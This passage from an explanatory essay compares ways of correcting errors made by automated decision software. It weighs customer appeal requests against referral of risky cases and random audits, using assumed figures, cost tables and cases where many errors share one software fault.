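Even $167 is more than correcting a $100 surcharge is worth to the customer. A more careful review at $60 would triple every cost in the table without changing their order. Reviewing cases one at a time makes more sense for decisions with more at stake, such as a refused mortgage or a suspended account.

### When requests beat referral

The assumption that wronged people ask for review no more often than others is probably too pessimistic. In the earlier example of Dana's insurer, they were 38 times as likely to ask. If they were nine times as likely here and 10% of all people still asked, 3,214 of the 10,000 requests would involve errors. Reviewers would correct about 1,930 of these errors, compared with 1,200 under referral.

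The result also depends on how well the software identifies its risky decisions. In the next table, the budget again covers 10,000 reviews under each design, and all the figures are still assumptions.

| Share of all errors in the riskiest 10% | Errors that referral corrects | How much likelier wronged people must be to ask for requests to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the software can't tell) | 300 | No likelier |
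| 20% | 600 | 2.1 times |
| 40% | 1,200 | 4.8 times |
| 60% | 1,800 | 8.1 times |

Requests therefore work better than referral when people can spot errors in their own cases better than the software can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. This is likely when the error is a wrong fact, such as someone else's accident or a job the person never held, but unlikely when a hidden formula gives too much weight to a postcode. People who are treated worse may also be less likely to ask for review. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-Leon and Howard, 2021) found that minority homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, were less likely to appeal their tax assessments and less likely to win if they did. Across the United States, assessments of minority owners' homes were 5–6% higher, relative to market price, than those of their neighbours.

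A decision-maker that reviews both requests and cases flagged by its software can compare their overturn rates to see which design works better, provided its reviewers are equally careful with both. In the example, reviewers overturn 12% of flagged cases, so they find more errors per review through requests if more than 12% of requests succeed. This comparison covers only past reviews. The next thousand requests may be weaker, as they were in Texas schools, and the next thousand flagged cases may also contain fewer errors.

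Using only one of the two designs would be a mistake, because they catch different errors. Referral can catch a wrong mark on a borderline essay because the software's confidence value is low, even though the pupil may not know that another marker would have given an extra point. Requests can catch an error like Dana's because she knows the accident isn't hers, even though the software attributes it to her with high confidence. Suppose referral works as in the first table and, among people whose cases aren't referred, 40% of those wronged ask for review, 4.8 times the rate among the rest. Requests would then add about 720 corrections to referral's 1,200, for roughly $170,000 more.

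### When many errors have one cause

So far each correction has helped one person. Now suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 errors come from ten software faults that each affected 100 people, and that the other 4,000 are unrelated. Whenever a reviewer corrects one of the 1,000, engineers find the fault and correct the decision for everyone else it affected. As before, wronged people are no more likely than others to ask for review.

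| Design | Corrected one at a time | Corrected if each fix reaches everyone with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Charged request, used by 1% | 30 | About 480 |
| Free one-step request, used by 10% | 300 | About 1,240 |
| Referral of the riskiest 10% | 1,200 | 1,200 to 1,960 |
| Random audit of 2% | 60 | About 750 |

The lower figure for referral applies if the software assigns high confidence to all 1,000 shared errors and refers none of them, and the higher figure applies if it refers them as often as other errors.

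The audit finds about seven of the ten faults for $40,000. Even if correcting each additional file costs another $20, the total is about $72 per correction, so review is still worthwhile for a $100 surcharge. Free requests reveal nearly all ten faults, while charged requests reveal four or five, and would reveal fewer if a fault mainly affected people who couldn't afford the fee.
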